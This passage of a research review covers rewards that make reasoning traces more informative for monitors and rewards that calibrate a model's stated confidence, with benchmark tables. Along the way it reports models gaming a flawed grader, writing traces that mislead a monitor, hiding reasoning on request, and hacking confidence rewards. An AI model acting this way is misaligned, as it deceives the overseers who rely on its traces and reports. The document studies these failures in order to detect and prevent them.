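| HarmBench | 60.5 → 70.2 | 63.8 → 74.6 | 71.4 → 80.2 | 25.7 → 19.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1 → 67.4 | 68.1 → 73.4 | 74.1 → 77.1 | 31.1 → 22.4 |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3 → 66.1 | 64.5 → 69.8 | 68.5 → 73.6 | 21.9 → 22.8 |

The probe and both monitors improved on every collection, which suggests that the model's traces became more informative and that its behaviour also became easier to predict. On SORRY-Bench, the rate of unsafe behaviour barely changed, so the gains there do not depend on making the model safer.

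The reward made little difference to the judge's scores when applied to the original GPT-OSS-120B. The score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 3.794 to 3.844, while the median trace grew by 44% and accuracy barely changed. The judge's scores had little room to improve because they were already near the maximum.

These results make it unlikely that using a model's own probabilities in a reward is harmful in itself. This kind of signal led to repetition and collapse in other experiments, but it made traces more useful when it measured the link between trace and output. However, Bakker and Anwar did not train the same model on a confidence reward, so this contrast is between separate studies.

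### Informative traces that are not faithful

A trace can predict an output without describing how the model reached it. In the trigonometry example from Barez and colleagues, the model worked backward from a hinted answer of 4. Its false derivation would have made 4 highly probable. It would also have earned a positive mutual-information reward if other traces in the group had led to other answers.

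*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), the earlier paper that introduced the reward, proves that a trace must have some mutual information with the model's output to help a monitor, but that this is not sufficient. A trace that lists a program's variable names makes the program easier to predict, but may reveal nothing about whether the program cheats. A trace also has mutual information with the output if it contains part of that output, or if it justifies an answer the model had already settled on.

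In the extreme, the reward could teach a model to copy its whole output into the trace. Anwar and colleagues did not see this happen. They suggest this is because models tend to reason in steps and the output is not yet settled while the model writes the trace. Copying is harder to rule out with one-word outputs. In nearly all of the ten customer-support examples that Bakker and Anwar publish, the retrained model's trace ends by stating its final answer, as the original model's trace often did too. A monitor that reads this answer learns what the model will say, which is useful for catching a false denial, but not what led the model to say it.

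Bakker and Anwar tested more directly whether the reasoning mattered, using the restarting method of Du and colleagues. They measured the share of traces in which at least one short passage changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the original GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond, this share rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error, while the traces grew from about 71 sentences to 115. For a smaller version of the model, on ethical questions with a cue towards one answer, the share rose from 24% to 32%, but the traces more than doubled in length and influential passages became less frequent. The traces were a little more likely to contain reasoning that affected the answer, but a reader had to go through more text to find it.

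The earlier paper tried to get models to say when they suspect a test, which they may not do otherwise. Qwen3-32B mentioned being evaluated in 11.8% of its traces before training. After training, it did so in 28.1% with the strongest limit on changes to the output and 7.2% with the weakest. The model also complied with far fewer harmful requests in every version, so Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the reward revealed existing suspicions or changed how the model behaved.

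### Codes that a person cannot read

The mutual information between a model's reasoning traces and its outputs measures how well the traces predict the outputs, regardless of what the traces mean. Suppose a model wrote hard-coded and proper programs equally often, but always announced the opposite kind in its trace. The traces would carry one bit of information about which kind it wrote, as much as if they were truthful, but a monitor that took them at face value would be wrong every time.

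The χ² limit discourages such a code, because the starting model's actions would usually match its trace. The swapped traces offer some evidence that the limit works, since the original model solved almost as many problems from them as the retrained one did. Monitors from a different model family also read the traces better after training, with GPT-4.1-nano reading the DeepSeek model's traces and Qwen3-32B reading the customer-support model's. Neither test would reveal a code that the starting model already used, because the limit preserves whatever its traces meant at the start.

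A model might also become better at hiding its reasoning on demand, even if its traces are readable by default. To test this, Bakker and Anwar measured how often models followed instructions restricting what they could write in a trace. After adjustment for trace length, the rate was 3.2% for the original GPT-OSS-120B, 6.1% after it learned to write shorter traces, and 6.0% or 7.0% after mutual-information training, depending on the budget. The mutual-information reward added little to the model's control over its traces, but it did not reverse the increase that came with shortening.

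Anwar and colleagues also added the mutual-information reward to ordinary reinforcement learning. In one task, a flawed grader accepted any negative number as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. A model trained to score well and satisfy a monitor reached 1/2 in its trace but answered −50. With the mutual-information reward added, the model reached 1/2 and gave that as its answer. The correct answer was 1/5, so the model was still wrong, but its trace now matched its answer.

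The reward worked less well when models had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Cheating fell but did not disappear. During that training, monitor accuracy tended to fall as mutual information rose, with a rank correlation of −0.42. A developer would therefore need to test monitors directly instead of relying on mutual information.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

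Calibration rewards apply to the confidence a model states in words or numbers. They use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. For a stated confidence q, the Brier rule gives a score of −(q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The logarithmic rule gives log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one.

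The table below gives the average scores for a model that is right 60% of the time. The last column uses an improper scoring rule, which adds q for a correct answer and subtracts q for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Brier | Logarithmic | Add or subtract q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.250 | −0.693 | 0.100 |
| 60% | −0.240 | −0.673 | 0.120 |
| 80% | −0.280 | −0.778 | 0.160 |
| 99% | −0.392 | −1.848 | 0.198 |

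The two proper rules peak at 60%. The simple rule keeps rising, so it would train the model to claim certainty whenever it was right more than half the time.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic rule. The model answers a question and then rates its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. Training rewards only the rating and treats the answer as fixed, so it should not change accuracy. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 63.1% of a set of trivia questions correctly, but its calibration error was 34.6%. The paper reports that training substantially improved calibration, including on tasks the model had not trained on.

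Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the answer and the confidence together. Their method, RLCR, adds the Brier score to the usual reward for a correct answer:

R = c − (q − c)²

If a model is right with probability p and states q = p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so a more accurate answer always earns more. This isn't true of the logarithmic rule. Under that rule, a model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence would average 0.600 − 0.673, or −0.07. It could get a higher reward, zero, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

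Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They found that it can occur on practical datasets when the reward allows it, and that rewards designed to prevent it resist it. *Rewarding Doubt* avoids the problem by leaving the answer out of the optimization.

### Effects on accuracy and calibration

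Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with training that rewards only correct answers. All figures are percentages.

| Training and test | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: answers only | Accuracy: RLCR | Calibration error: before | Calibration error: answers only | Calibration error: RLCR |
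|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 39.7 | 63.0 | 62.1 | 53 | 37 | 3 |
| HotpotQA, six other tasks | 53.3 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 40 | 46 | 21 |
| Mathematics, same subject | 56.1 | 72.9 | 72.7 | 39 | 26 | 10 |
| Mathematics, five other tasks | 47.8 | 52.5 | 50.9 | 45 | 49 | 25 |

RLCR made the model much better calibrated with little loss of accuracy, but its calibration errors on unfamiliar tasks remained large. The model could still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

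*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* reported less favourable results for RLCR in a separate test. On five mathematics benchmarks, RLCR reached 61.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 18.9%, while ordinary GRPO reached 62.1% with an error of 13.0%. The comparison is uneven because the GRPO model's confidence came from a probe, not from its own statements. But the study also found that giving the Brier term more weight improved calibration and lowered accuracy. Damani and colleagues' proof shows that the best possible policy is both accurate and calibrated, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy.

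### Where the doubt appears

In *Rewarding Doubt*, the model expresses doubt only as a number. In RLCR, the model also writes an analysis of what might be wrong, but only after it has answered. So the analysis cannot have influenced the answer, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning before the answer would see no difference.

The analysis helps the model choose its confidence score. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, the calibration error rose from 3% to 9%. The model trained on correct answers alone had an error of 37%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the written analysis. On mathematics, the analyses were often generic and did not point to particular steps. Damani and colleagues improved them by first training the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This extra stage also improved calibration further, but it lowered accuracy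 on other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* gives the clearest evidence of doubt inside the trace. Its method uses a probe to estimate confidence at several points in the reasoning, and rewards the model for being more confident at points from which it usually succeeds than at points from which it usually fails. Training this way largely preserved phrases such as "let me reconsider", which ordinary GRPO suppressed. The reward does not refer to those phrases, and the study did not check whether they appeared where the reasoning was weak.

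### What each reward gives a confident mistake

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model writes four traces. Two traces give the right answer a probability of 0.95, and two give the wrong answer a probability of 0.95. The model always gives the answer it favours and states 95% confidence. Scoring only the answer, as a single token, gives these rewards:

| Reward | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Needs the correct answer? |
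|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (log-probability of the model's answer) | −0.05 | −0.05 | No |
| Likelihood (log-probability of the correct answer) | −0.05 | −3.00 | Yes |
| Mutual information | +0.64 | +0.64 | No |
| Calibration (RLCR) | +1.00 | −0.90 | Yes |

The confidence and mutual-information rewards do not distinguish the mistake from the correct answer, but they encourage different things. The confidence reward is high because the model is confident in its answer, while the mutual-information reward is high because the trace makes the answer predictable. The likelihood reward pushes the model away from the reasoning that led to the mistake. RLCR does too, but its penalty would have dropped to 0.0025 if the model had stated 5% confidence.

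If all four traces favoured the wrong answer equally, the confidence reward would still be −0.05, close to its maximum. The mutual-information reward would fall to zero, because the output would not depend on which trace produced it. The likelihood reward would be −3.00 for every trace, which gives GRPO no signal for choosing between them, although methods that also train on the reference answer could still learn from it. RLCR would give a higher reward to any response that stated a lower confidence, so it could teach the model to warn a reader even when all its attempts were wrong.
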